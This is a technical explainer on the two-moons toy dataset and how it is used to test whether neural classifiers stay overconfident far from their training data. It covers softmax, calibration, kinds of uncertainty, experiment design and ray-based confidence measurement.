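# The two-moons dataset as a test of how confident neural classifiers are away from their training data

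## The two-moons dataset and the question it is used to ask

Two moons is a synthetic dataset for two-class classification. Its points lie in the plane, scattered around two interlocking half-circles, and each point is labeled by the half-circle it came from. Machine-learning researchers have long used it as a quick visual check on new methods. Those who study uncertainty train a small neural network on it and then check how confident the network's predictions are in the rest of the plane, where it had no data. Many networks are nearly certain about points far from anything in the training set, and much research has tried to explain that result and to find classifiers that avoid it.

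### The two arcs

Most researchers generate the points with `make_moons`, a function in the Python library scikit-learn. A parameter t runs in even steps from 0 to π, and the two classes start out as the arcs

- class 0: (cos t, sin t)
- class 1: (1 − cos t, 0.5 − sin t)

The first moon is the upper half of a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The second is the lower half of a circle of radius 1 around (1, 0.5), as *Learning via nonlinear conjugate gradients and depth-varying neural ODEs* (Baravdish, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) also describes it. The function then adds Gaussian noise to both coordinates of every point, drawing each value independently from a bell curve centred on zero. The user chooses the standard deviation, σ.

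The map from (x, y) to (1 − x, 0.5 − y) is a half-turn about (0.5, 0.25). It takes the point for a given t on one arc to the point for the same t on the other, so the pair of moons is symmetric about that point. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the half-turn also swaps the noisy classes, so the two classes are exactly equally likely at the centre.

The noiseless arcs are 0.5 apart at their closest. The left tip of the lower moon, (0, 0.5), is that far below the top of the upper moon, (0, 1). By symmetry, the right tip of the upper moon, (1, 0), is equally far above the bottom of the lower moon, (1, −0.5). No other part of the lower moon is closer. Its left end, down to the horizontal axis, stays within 0.5 of the origin and so at least 0.5 inside the unit circle. Below the axis, the nearest point of the upper moon is its tip (1, 0), at a distance of √(1.25 − sin t), which is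 never less than 0.5. The right end of the lower moon is more than 0.86 from the upper moon.

The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to this gap. For a point that starts at the crown, (0, 1), the chance that noise pushes it below the halfway height of 0.75 is about 0.6% at σ = 0.1, 11% at σ = 0.2 and 27% at σ = 0.4. The same function can therefore produce classes that are almost cleanly separable or classes that overlap badly, so a two-moons plot is hard to interpret without its σ. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) maps uncertainty at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.4, each with 30 and with 100 points, to vary overlap and scarcity of data separately.

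### Logits, softmax and confidence

A neural classifier for this data takes the two coordinates of a point and computes two scores, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if the logits are 3 and 1, then e³ is about 20.1 and e¹ is about 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. The confidence is the larger probability, 0.88 in this example, and with two classes it is always at least 0.5.

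The confidence depends only on the logit gap, the larger logit minus the smaller, and equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). Logits of 103 and 101 give 0.88, as does any other pair with a gap of 2. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 5 gives 0.993, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995.

The two probabilities must sum to one, so the output cannot represent "neither". A softmax classifier can indicate uncertainty only by making the logits nearly equal, and it produces the same output for a point on the border between the classes. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, give this as a reason for replacing softmax with a network that can reject both classes.

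### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among the inputs on which its confidence is 0.8, it gets about 80% right. Calibration is always relative to some population of inputs, usually the one that supplied the training data. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, trained a small network on two moons with the central square of data missing. Its expected calibration error, roughly the average difference between confidence and accuracy, was 0.066 over ten runs. They measured this on 1,000 fresh points from the moons, so the figure doesn't depend on what the network does far from them, for example at (10, 10).

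In their other example, a one-dimensional regression problem, they fitted four kinds of model to data from a finite interval and counted how often the models' prediction intervals contained the true value. All four came close to the nominal rate on test points inside the training interval, but clearly missed it when the count included points beyond the interval. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) similarly point out that calibrating a classifier's confidence well on the original inputs does not by itself enable it to detect inputs unlike them.

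An input that does not come from the distribution that produced the training data is usually called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The point (10, 10), about twelve units from the nearest arc, is clearly OOD. The distinction is less clear for points nearer the arcs, because Gaussian noise has no cutoff distance. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that two moons has no official definition of which regions are in-distribution, and it constructs one from an estimate of the data's density.

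An input can be OOD without being far away. An input is far away if its distance from the training data is large compared with the spread of that data. The centre of symmetry, (0.5, 0.25), is 0.44 from either arc. At σ = 0.1 that is more than four standard deviations, so a training set will almost never contain a point there, but the distance is still small compared with the spread of the whole dataset.

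### Two kinds of uncertainty

With σ = 0.4, both moons scatter points around (0, 0.75), halfway across the narrowest gap between them. Even if a researcher collected a million more points there and learned the exact proportions of the two classes, the label of the next point would still be uncertain. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, and it remains with unlimited data because the classes overlap. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3 that looks like an 8. At (10, 10), by contrast, there is no data, and many models that make similar predictions on the moons make different ones there. Uncertainty from lack of data, or from not knowing the right model, is called epistemic.

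The most common way to put numbers on the split uses a collection of models that all fit the data, and it measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 for a certain prediction and log 2 ≈ 0.693 for an even one. Average the models' predictions at a point, and

entropy of the average = average entropy of the single models + mutual information,

where the last term measures how much the models disagree. Suppose two models both give class 0 a probability of 0.5 at some point. The total is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. At another point one model gives 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.693, but each model alone has an entropy of only 0.056, which leaves 0.637 for disagreement. A single softmax network supplies one prediction, and from one prediction nobody can compute the split. Even with many models, as Haußmann and colleagues point out, the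 first term equals the aleatoric part exactly only if each model is perfectly calibrated.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, whose popularity in machine learning it traces to work from 2016 and 2017, contains contradictions, and it proposes a replacement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects more specifically to equating epistemic uncertainty with uncertainty that more data removes. It constructs a problem with no aleatoric uncertainty in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the remaining uncertainty, but a single observation of another kind removes it. The far corners of the two-moons plane are similar in practice, because `make_moons` at σ = 0.1 could run for years without producing a labelled point near (10, 10).

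It is also unclear what the aleatoric uncertainty should be far from the data. *JUCAL* (2026) observes that where epistemic uncertainty is high, one usually does not know whether aleatoric uncertainty is high or low. On two moons, *UQGAN* (2022) reports high aleatoric uncertainty between the classes, as intended, but also far from the data. The high values far from the data had a numerical cause, since all the method's class estimates there had fallen to the same tiny minimum value, which made the classes look equally likely.

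### From semi-supervised learning to uncertainty

By 2003, two moons was also being used to study semi-supervised learning, where a few examples have labels and most do not. In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues used a toy problem with "two intertwining moons" and one labelled point on each. A nearest-neighbour rule and a support vector machine failed to recover the moons because the tip of one crescent sits inside the other, so points separated by a short straight-line distance can belong to different moons. Their own algorithm had every point repeatedly pass its label to its neighbours, and over the course of 400 rounds the two labels spread along the crescents. In a companion paper, *Ranking on Data Manifolds*, Zhou, Weston and colleagues picked a point on the upper moon and showed that ranking by plain distance places the near end of the lower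 moon above the far end of the upper one.

Every point that mattered in those papers lay on a moon. The blank part of the picture was just background.

Research on uncertainty came to focus on the part of the two-moons plane that has no data. By 2020, van Amersfoort and colleagues were using the dataset to show where a classifier was certain and where it was not. *Know Your Limits* (2020) used 500 training points at σ = 0.125 to study how ReLU networks, the common kind whose units output max(0, input), behave away from their data. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) called the dataset a "well-known toy setup". Its use has since extended beyond small networks. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses it to split the uncertainty of large language models that learn the task from examples in their prompt into components.

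### Why this dataset

Authors mostly say they use the two-moons dataset because it is easy to plot. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (2025) and *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) both give this reason. With two input coordinates, a researcher can evaluate the classifier on a grid and see its behaviour over the whole region around the data, as well as how far any point is from the data. An image has thousands of coordinates, so any plot can show only a small part of the input space.

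Two round blobs would be just as easy to draw, but separating the moons requires a boundary that bends. The lower moon's tip at (0, 0.5) lies inside the half-disc enclosed by the upper moon, so any straight line with the whole upper moon on one side has that tip on the same side. A linear classifier therefore cannot separate the moons, and a network has to use its hidden units.

The task is easy for a network to learn. Baravdish and colleagues trained on 1,000 points at σ = 0.07 and reached 100% accuracy on test points within about one pass through the data. This is useful because when nearly every method classifies nearly every point correctly, accuracy does not distinguish the methods, and failure to learn the task cannot explain a strange confidence value in a region without data.

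Gaussian clusters are the obvious alternative, and their true class probabilities follow from a short formula. For two round clusters of equal size and spread, with centres m₀ and m₁, the correct logit gap is (m₁ − m₀)·x/σ² plus a constant. This is linear in x, so the best boundary is a straight line and a model with no hidden units can match the truth. Knowing the true probabilities also lets researchers compare a method's reported uncertainty with the actual error, which two-moons studies often don't do. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) made this comparison on Gaussian data and found that a method based on distance to the class centres reported high epistemic uncertainty in all four corners of the plot, although the actual error was not uniformly higher there. A two-moons plot shows only distance from the data, which is different from the likelihood of being wrong.

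Other arrangements of clusters can separate the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly than the moons do. The "X" dataset in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) places one class along each diagonal, so the classes overlap heavily in the middle and the data thins out in four regions around the edge. In two moons at low noise, the region between the moons is both ambiguous and empty, so low confidence there could be due to either.

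One-dimensional examples are even simpler. The training data fills an interval, and a single curve shows the full prediction inside and outside it. But on a line, there are only two directions leading away from the data. In the plane, rays lead outward in every direction, and a network may behave well along one ray and badly along another.

### The demand for low confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues argue that any classifier should, as a minimal requirement, avoid high-confidence predictions far away from its training data. Their reasons come from safety-critical uses. When confidence on a strange input is low, an autonomous car can fall back on redundant sensors, and a medical diagnosis system can send the case to a human doctor. Neither fallback is triggered if the classifier returns a confidence of 0.999 for an input unlike anything in its training set. Hein and colleagues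 proved that the confidence of ReLU networks does approach certainty along almost every ray from the origin.

Training does not ensure that a classifier has low confidence far from its training data, because the training loss is computed only on that data. It is also debatable whether low confidence there is always right. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a problem with two features, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. The classifier is then given an input where the first feature is 1 and the second is 1,000. If the features are medical measurements, a value of 1,000 is alarming and the classifier should flag it. If the second feature is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The training data is identical in both cases, so the designer has to decide whether to require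 low confidence far away based on what the inputs mean. The coordinates in two moons have no meaning, so there is no such basis for the requirement in that dataset.

Authors can therefore count quite different pictures as successes. For van Amersfoort and colleagues, the "ideal result" on two moons is a classifier that is certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) trains a network with 16 hidden units on the same dataset and treats high uncertainty near the decision boundary and low uncertainty farther away as validation. If that pattern held across the whole plane, the network would be nearly certain at (10, 10), which is what Hein and colleagues want to rule out.

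## Generating the data, training the classifier and mapping its confidence

A two-moons experiment has seven steps: draw the points, scale the inputs, choose a network, train it, check its accuracy on fresh points, evaluate it on a grid, and plot the confidence at two zoom levels. The experiment runs quickly. *SNGP Distance Awareness on Two Moons*, an example script for the Python library probly, trains a twelve-layer network and maps its uncertainty in 23 seconds. At nearly every step, a choice can change the confidence map without changing the accuracy.

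### Drawing the points

The scikit-learn function `make_moons` takes the number of points, the noise σ and a random seed. Its reference page, *sklearn.datasets.make_moons*, defines the number as the total over both moons, unless the user passes a pair of numbers. Papers often count per class instead. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced SNGP, a method that gives a network a last layer whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The paper samples 500 points per class, twice as many in total as a notebook that calls `make_moons` with 500.

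Published experiments use as few as 30 points, and *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* uses the most, 2,000. The function spaces points evenly along each arc, which has length π, before adding noise. With 30 points in total, neighbours start 0.22 apart, about twice the noise at σ = 0.1, so the moons have visible gaps. With 500 points the spacing is 0.013, and more points mainly improve the estimate of the class proportions near the boundary.

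More data hardly extends the region the points cover. At σ = 0.1, the largest displacement is typically about 0.35 among 500 points and about 0.53 among a million. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) increased the training set from 250 points to 10,000 on a different two-dimensional dataset, with two overlapping classes spread around the origin. For three of its four neural methods, the reported uncertainty far from the data stayed near zero at every training-set size.

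The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the gap of 0.5 between the arcs, which is five standard deviations wide at σ = 0.1, two and a half at σ = 0.2, and one and a quarter at σ = 0.4. For studying far-away inputs, 0.1 is the natural choice, and a common one, because the network can then classify nearly every point correctly and little of its uncertainty comes from overlap between the classes. A visible band of real ambiguity requires more noise. *BALI* (2024), which trains networks by Bayesian inference one layer at a time, uses σ = 0.2 with 128 points. At σ = 0.4 the classes overlap heavily, which suits a test of whether a method can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The data also spreads much farther, with a largest displacement of about 1.2 among 100 points, so "far away" starts farther out.

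σ alone does not always describe the data. TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* uses σ = 0.1 but then moves the upper moon by (−0.1, 0.2) and the lower one by (0.1, −0.2), which widens the gap to about 0.78. Relative to the gap, this noise is equivalent to σ = 0.064 on the standard arcs.

### Scaling the inputs

Standardising the inputs means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Default initial weights and learning rates suit inputs of about unit size, and the two-moons coordinates are already about that size. Neither TensorFlow nor probly scales them, and nor does *Two-moons Classification*, a notebook for the Python library Fortuna.

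Standardising the data changes its geometry. At σ = 0.1 the standard deviations are about 0.87 horizontally and 0.50 vertically, so the half-circles become half-ellipses, stretched vertically by a factor of 1.7 relative to the horizontal, and the point (10, 10) moves to about (10.9, 19.3). A network's first layer could undo this, but training has a different starting point and may well produce a different confidence map.

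The grid needs the same transformation, with the means and standard deviations of the training data. If the code standardises the grid by its own statistics, it shrinks any window, however wide, to within 1.73 units of the origin in each coordinate. The standardised moons lie in almost exactly that region, so the grid no longer contains points far from the training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues similarly normalised unfamiliar images in the same way as the training images, and warned that leaving this out makes the problem artificially simple.

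A classifier with binary inputs can distinguish far-away points from points near the training data only if their encodings differ. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (2025) studies a classifier built from logical rules and encodes each coordinate as a string of bits, including one extra bit for values beyond the largest in the training data. Without these extra bits, (10, 10) would have the same code as a point at the upper right edge of the data.

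### Choosing the network

Three hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, the size van Amersfoort and colleagues used, are enough for the task. With two output logits, this network has 942 weights and biases. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023) uses three layers of 100 units on 200 points. The SNGP paper uses twelve residual layers (layers that add their input to their output) of 128 units each, or about 200,000 parameters for 1,000 points. According to probly, this depth is meant to show that SNGP still responds to distance in a deep network. A small network is better for understanding why a plain network is confident at a given point, because it has few enough linear regions to inspect.

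The activation function should match the claim under test. The theorem by Hein and colleagues concerns ReLU networks, so a test of it needs ReLU units. *BALI* uses three layers of 256 tanh units, whose outputs always lie between −1 and 1. The logit gap of such a network is bounded, because each unit contributes at most the difference between its two output weights. The bound can still be high. If those differences average 0.05, 256 units allow a gap of 12.8, which is a confidence of 0.999997. Normalisation layers also matter. The network in probly uses ReLU but is not piecewise linear, because it rescales the activations inside every residual layer.

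### Training length and weight decay

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, it can reduce this loss further by multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1. Doubling the logits turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.988 and a confidence of 0.99 into 0.9999. The decisions and accuracy stay the same, but the uncertain band on the map becomes narrower, so the map depends on how long the network was trained.

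Epochs, or passes through the data, are a poor unit for comparing training lengths, because the number of weight updates per epoch depends on the batch size. Fortuna and TensorFlow both train for 100 epochs, but Fortuna makes about 200 updates and TensorFlow makes about 800. Van Amersfoort and colleagues make about 480 updates in 30 epochs, and probly makes 1,500 updates in 1,500 epochs.

Weight decay counteracts this growth by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for their own model. They compared that model with a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, and switched weight decay off for the ensemble to encourage its members to differ. The reason is sensible, but it means their two maps differ in regularisation as well as in method.

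### Checking accuracy and repeating the run

The accuracy check needs fresh points from the same generator. Fortuna calls `make_moons` three times with different seeds, for training, validation and test sets of 500 points each. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), the follow-up to the SNGP paper, trains all its models to nearly 100% test accuracy before comparing their maps. Without this check, a network that has learned nothing could appear correctly uncertain far from the data, because it gives about 0.5 everywhere. At σ = 0.4 the moons overlap too much for any classifier to come close to 100%, so the target has to be the best accuracy possible at that noise level.

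One run is not enough, because the result depends on the random draw of the data, the initial weights and the order of the batches. Grefsrud and colleagues therefore trained every network 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. This is a reasonable way to pick a classifier, but validation points come from the same distribution as the training points, so the loss on them hardly constrains behaviour far from the training data. Discarding the other 19 runs also discards the evidence of how much that behaviour varies.

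It is better to keep all the runs and plot either several maps or the average and minimum confidence at each grid point. The average should be taken over the confidences. Averaging the class probabilities first gives the map of an ensemble, which is a different classifier and has low confidence wherever confident networks predict different classes.

### Evaluating two grids

The last step evaluates the network at every point of a grid. The table compares settings from three code examples and from *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*. That paper's model is a pretrained transformer that takes the labelled points as part of its input, so it needs no training on the moons. The last column gives the largest distance from any point in the window to the nearest arc.

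| Source | Points | σ | Model | Weight updates | Window | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna | 500 | 0.1 | residual ReLU network, 6 layers of 128 | about 200 | x from −3 to 4, y from −1.5 to 2 | 2.6 |
| TensorFlow | 1,000 | 0.1, arcs moved apart | residual ReLU network, 6 layers of 128 | about 800 | x from −3.5 to 3.5, y from −2.5 to 2.5 | 3.6 |
| probly | 500 | 0.05 | residual network with SNGP, 12 layers of 128 | 1,500 | x and y from −3 to 3 | 3.6 |
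| *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers* | 30 or 100 | 0.1 | pretrained transformer | none | x and y from −1.5 to 2.6 | 2.2 |
| *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers* | 30 or 100 | 0.4 | pretrained transformer | none | x from −3 to 3.6, y from −2.5 to 3.1 | 3.3 |

None of these windows extends four units from the arcs, whereas (10, 10) is about twelve units away. A single window cannot show both regions well, so it makes sense to draw two maps. A close map, for example with x from −2 to 3 and y from −1.5 to 2, shows the boundary and the gap between the moons. A wide map, with both coordinates from about −20 to 20, shows the region far from them. A grid of 100 by 100 needs only 10,000 evaluations per map, but neighbouring points on the wide map are 0.4 apart, so the uncertain band may fall between them in places. Fortuna and TensorFlow also both smooth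 their plots by interpolating between grid points, which can make a sharp transition look gradual.

### Reading the map

On the close map of a well-trained network, confidence is high on both moons and drops to 0.5 along a curve between them. This curve is the decision boundary, where the logits are equal. Every continuous two-class classifier that predicts both classes has one, so the low-confidence band around it is not evidence that the network responds to missing data. The band's width depends on how steeply the logit gap rises on either side, and hence on the noise, the length of training and the weight decay. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* found that the methods it compared behave similarly near the boundary, so differences between methods are worth looking for elsewhere.

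Confidence in the gap between the moons is harder to interpret because the centre of the gap is ambiguous as well as empty. An empty point clearly nearer to one moon is a better test, such as (0, 2), which is one unit above the upper moon. If the confidence there is 0.99, the network has extended the nearest moon's class into empty space.

In the outer area, a plain network typically shows two large regions of high confidence, one per class, separated by the low-confidence band, which extends to the edge of the window. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe the dividing line as a diagonal that separates the top left from the bottom right. Fortuna describes its network as clearly overconfident far from the training data. The map in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* instead shows probabilities close to 0.5 both at the border between the moons and outside the range of the training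 data.

The plain network's uncertainty depends on the logit gap. TensorFlow explains the network's pattern by saying that uncertainty depends only on the distance from the decision boundary. This is a useful approximation, but two points equally far from the boundary can have quite different gaps if the gap rises more steeply near one of them.

High confidence in the outer area is consistent with the generator. Gaussian noise could in principle carry a point from either moon to (10, 10), but the nearest point of the lower moon is 12.4 units away and the nearest point of the upper moon is 13.1. With σ = 0.1, the odds in favour of the lower moon are the exponential of roughly (13.1² − 12.4²)/(2 × 0.1²), or more than e^900 to one. A classifier that knew the generator exactly would therefore be practically certain that the point belonged to the lower moon. Requiring a confidence of 0.5 there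 assumes instead that a point at (10, 10) almost surely came from some other process, about which the training data gives no information.

### How a map misleads

Suppose the logit gap along some direction equals the distance from the data. The confidence is 0.93 at 2.6 units, the limit of Fortuna's window, and 0.999994 at 12 units. A window that ends too soon can therefore make a network's confidence look moderate when it is still rising. Tests with explicit OOD points also carry this risk. TensorFlow adds a cluster of them around (2.5, −1.75), only 1.5 units from its lower moon. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided the problem by placing one test set 80 to 120 units from the origin and another 700 to 1,000 units away, while most of their data lay within 30 units.

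Colour scales hide differences between high confidences. On a linear scale from 0.5 to 1, a confidence of 0.9 sits at 80% of the scale and 0.999 at 99.8%, and many colour maps make these look alike. Yet if the confidences are right, 0.9 means one error in ten and 0.999 means one in a thousand. Plotting entropy helps separate these two values, because it falls from 47% of its maximum at 0.9 to 1.1% at 0.999, but 0.999 and 0.999999 still look the same. For a single two-class network, confidence and entropy are both functions of the logit gap and have the same contours, so the simplest remedy is to label contour lines at 0.6, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, or to plot the gap directly.

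Rescaling each panel separately causes another kind of error. TensorFlow divides every map by its own largest value, and van Amersfoort and colleagues also normalise colours within the figure. This does little harm for a plain network, because its uncertainty reaches the maximum somewhere on the boundary. But a measure such as the disagreement between models might peak at 0.02 in one panel and at 0.6 in the next, and both panels would show the same brightest colour. probly avoids this by fixing its scale from 0 to 1.

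Clipping can have a similar effect. Fortuna plots two OOD scores, one based on Mahalanobis distance (which allows for the spread of the data in each direction) and one based on a density estimate, and clips each at a maximum for display. Its code computes both maximums from the Mahalanobis scores, so the contrast in the density panel depends on the scale of those scores. Fortuna judges the density panel better, but the comparison would be safer if that panel's maximum came from the density scores.

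Tuning is harder to detect from a published figure. The model of van Amersfoort and colleagues has a length scale that sets how quickly certainty falls with distance from a class centre. They report that the two-moons picture needed a small value, between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy did not depend on it. They were stricter with images, where they chose the length scale by validation accuracy and refused to tune another setting on the unfamiliar images they would test on, because that would give their method an unfair advantage. On two moons, the picture was both the guide for choosing the length scale and the result. The probly script also has a known target, since it is written to replicate a figure from the SNGP work, and its comments mark the residual network as "CRITICAL". Such a picture shows that a method can produce the desired pattern, but not how often it does so with settings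 chosen in advance. A run with a single seed doesn't show how often either.

### A score that marks the boundary between classes

Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping, or HCM, the method in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, replaces softmax probabilities with a geometric score. With two classes, the training target is the vector (1, 0) or (0, 1). HCM splits the prediction into a magnitude R and a direction vector d, which should have length 1, and defines the uncertainty as

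u = R · | ‖d‖ − 1 |,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Nothing forces the length to be exactly 1, and the method treats any deviation as a warning.

The score is high at the class boundary because the training loss is the squared error. Where a share p of the points belongs to class 0, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the average target, (p, 1 − p). At p = 0.5 this prediction has length 0.71, so with R = 1 the score u is 0.29. At p = 1 the length is 1 and the score is 0. The two-moons experiment flags samples with u above 0.15, which under the same assumptions means a class probability between 0.17 and 0.83. Near the data, u therefore gives much the same information as softmax confidence.

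The plots fit this account, with u high near the boundary and low farther away. The experiment would be hard to repeat exactly because the main text describes a network with one hidden layer of 16 ReLU units, the appendix describes one with two hidden layers, and neither states the number of points or the amount of noise.

The plots show where the classes are hard to tell apart, but they include u only at samples from the moons. "Farther away" therefore means farther from the boundary and still on a moon, where a low score is right. The plots contain no information about (10, 10). The paper's main theoretical result doesn't fill this gap. It proves that a large u implies a large prediction error, provided the error in R is comparatively small, but a small u doesn't guarantee a small prediction error. For example, if the network outputs (1, 0) with R = 1 and the right answer is (0, 1), then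 u is 0 even though the prediction is completely wrong.

The score might still be high far from the moons. If the network's output layers are linear, d is piecewise linear in the input, and its length will usually grow along a line leading outward, which raises u. The paper's other experiments give mixed evidence on unfamiliar inputs. In a one-dimensional regression problem, the uncertainty widened outside the training interval. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an HCM threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 69% of images from other datasets, compared with 37% for ordinary softmax confidence. Training on blends of images from different classes reduced HCM's figure to 42%. For two moons, evaluating u on a wide grid would show whether it is high far from the data.

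## Measuring confidence along a line outward from the data

A wide confidence map shows where a classifier is confident, but its colours saturate too early to show how confidence changes with distance. Sampling along a ray gives a curve instead. The measurement needs a starting point c, a direction v of length 1 and a growing distance t, and it evaluates the classifier at

x(t) = c + t·v.

For two moons, the natural starting point is the centre of symmetry, (0.5, 0.25), which is also the mean of the data. Because v has length 1, t is the distance from that centre. At σ = 0.1, nearly all of the data lies within two units of the centre, so t = 10 is far from the data.

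At each t the researcher records both logits and plots two curves, the confidence and the logit gap. Subtracting the logits in a fixed order, class 0 minus class 1, is useful because the sign then shows the predicted class and the absolute value is the gap.

### Why the gap needs its own curve

The confidence of a typical ReLU network reaches the top of the plot within a few units and stays there. That flat line could come from a gap between the two logits that levels off at 12, or from one that keeps rising by 5 with every unit of distance. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that confidence can approach 1 along a line only if the gap grows without limit. Confidence therefore approaches 1 if the gap keeps rising, but levels off at about 0.999994 if the gap levels off at 12.

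| Logit gap | Confidence | Probability of the other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | exactly 1 even in 64-bit arithmetic | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |

Once the gap is above 4 or so, each further 2.3 divides the other class's probability by ten.

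The last two rows result from rounding. The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), and a computer that stores numbers with b significant bits rounds 1 + e^(−gap) to 1 once the gap exceeds b·ln 2. In *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Maaz (2026) derives this threshold, which is 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, 36.7 for 64-bit numbers, and 5.5 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant bits. Floating-point numbers are much more finely spaced near 0 than near 1, so in 32-bit arithmetic the smaller probability stays accurate up to a gap of about 88, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) explain in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. Someone who has only the probabilities can therefore plot the smaller one on a logarithmic scale, although plotting the gap itself is safer.

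Confidence can become almost flat while the gap keeps rising steadily, so its slope is weak evidence of how the gap is changing. *Know Your Limits* plots how strongly several models' uncertainty responds to small input changes on two moons, and finds large, open-ended areas where it barely responds. If the gap rises at a rate s and the confidence is p, the confidence changes at a rate of s·p·(1 − p). With a gap of 20 and s = 5, that is about one part in a hundred million per unit of distance.

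### Scaling an input, or leaving from the centre

Hein and colleagues state their theorem for inputs multiplied by a growing factor δ. These inputs also follow a straight line, but the line points away from the origin of the coordinate system, and the result depends on where the origin is.

The origin is an awkward point to scale from in the raw two-moons coordinates. It is the centre of the upper moon's circle, and the lower moon passes close to it. Scaling the lower-moon point (0.134, 0) by a factor of δ = 10 gives (1.34, 0), which is still among the data. The same factor sends the lower moon's outer tip, (2, 0.5), about 20 units away. At δ = 2, the inner tip, (0, 0.5), lands exactly on the top of the upper moon. A plot of average confidence against δ therefore mixes points at very different distances from the data, some of which are passing through the other class.

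Standardising the inputs moves the origin to the data mean and removes much of the problem. Starting every ray at c = (0.5, 0.25) has the same benefit without changing the data, and all rays are the same distance from c at a given t. The theorem still applies, because moving the origin to c only changes the biases in the first layer.

*Know Your Limits* uses a third scheme, which multiplies a single coordinate so that each point moves parallel to an axis. This suits the paper's motivating case, a patient record with one extreme value. On two moons, however, the scheme tests only four directions, and a point does not move if its chosen coordinate is zero.

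The choice of direction can reverse a test's result. Rashid and colleagues tested a digit classifier with an extra "none of these" class on two kinds of far-away input. At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, the classifier wrongly accepted 0% of scaled noise but 99.9% of noise moved in random directions. The scaled noise had only positive coordinates, so the equivalent test in the plane would cover only the top right quadrant.

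### Distances, directions and the class boundary

Along a ray, the logit gap of a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and most of the kinks are usually near the data. A sensible schedule increases t in steps of 0.05 up to t = 3 and then by 10% at a time up to 1,000, which takes about 120 evaluations per ray. If the slope between t = 100 and t = 300 equals the slope between t = 300 and t = 1,000, the ray has most likely entered its last linear region. On log-log axes, a gap that grows in proportion to t appears as a line of slope 1.

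The number of directions matters because too few can miss the low-confidence band around the class boundary. Suppose the boundary is a straight line through the centre and the gap rises by 5 per unit of distance on either side. Confidence is then below 0.99 within 0.92 units of the boundary. Seen from the centre, this band spans about 5.3 degrees on each side of the boundary at t = 10 and 0.5 degrees at t = 100. Counting both ends of the boundary, it covers about 6% of all directions at t = 10 and 0.6% at t = 100. With 36 rays, one every 10 degrees, a researcher may well miss the band at t = 100. With 360 rays, a couple will probably fall inside it, and the whole measurement takes only about as many evaluations as four 100 by 100 grids.

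These few rays should stay in the results but need separate treatment. On a ray exactly parallel to the boundary, the two logits grow at the same rate, so the gap between them stays constant and the confidence can stay at any level below 1. *Know Your Limits* discusses this exception for boundaries parallel to an axis. In one of its figures, about 6.3% of the plotted points fail its theorem's condition on the slopes, and all of these points lie in the same open-ended region at the top right.

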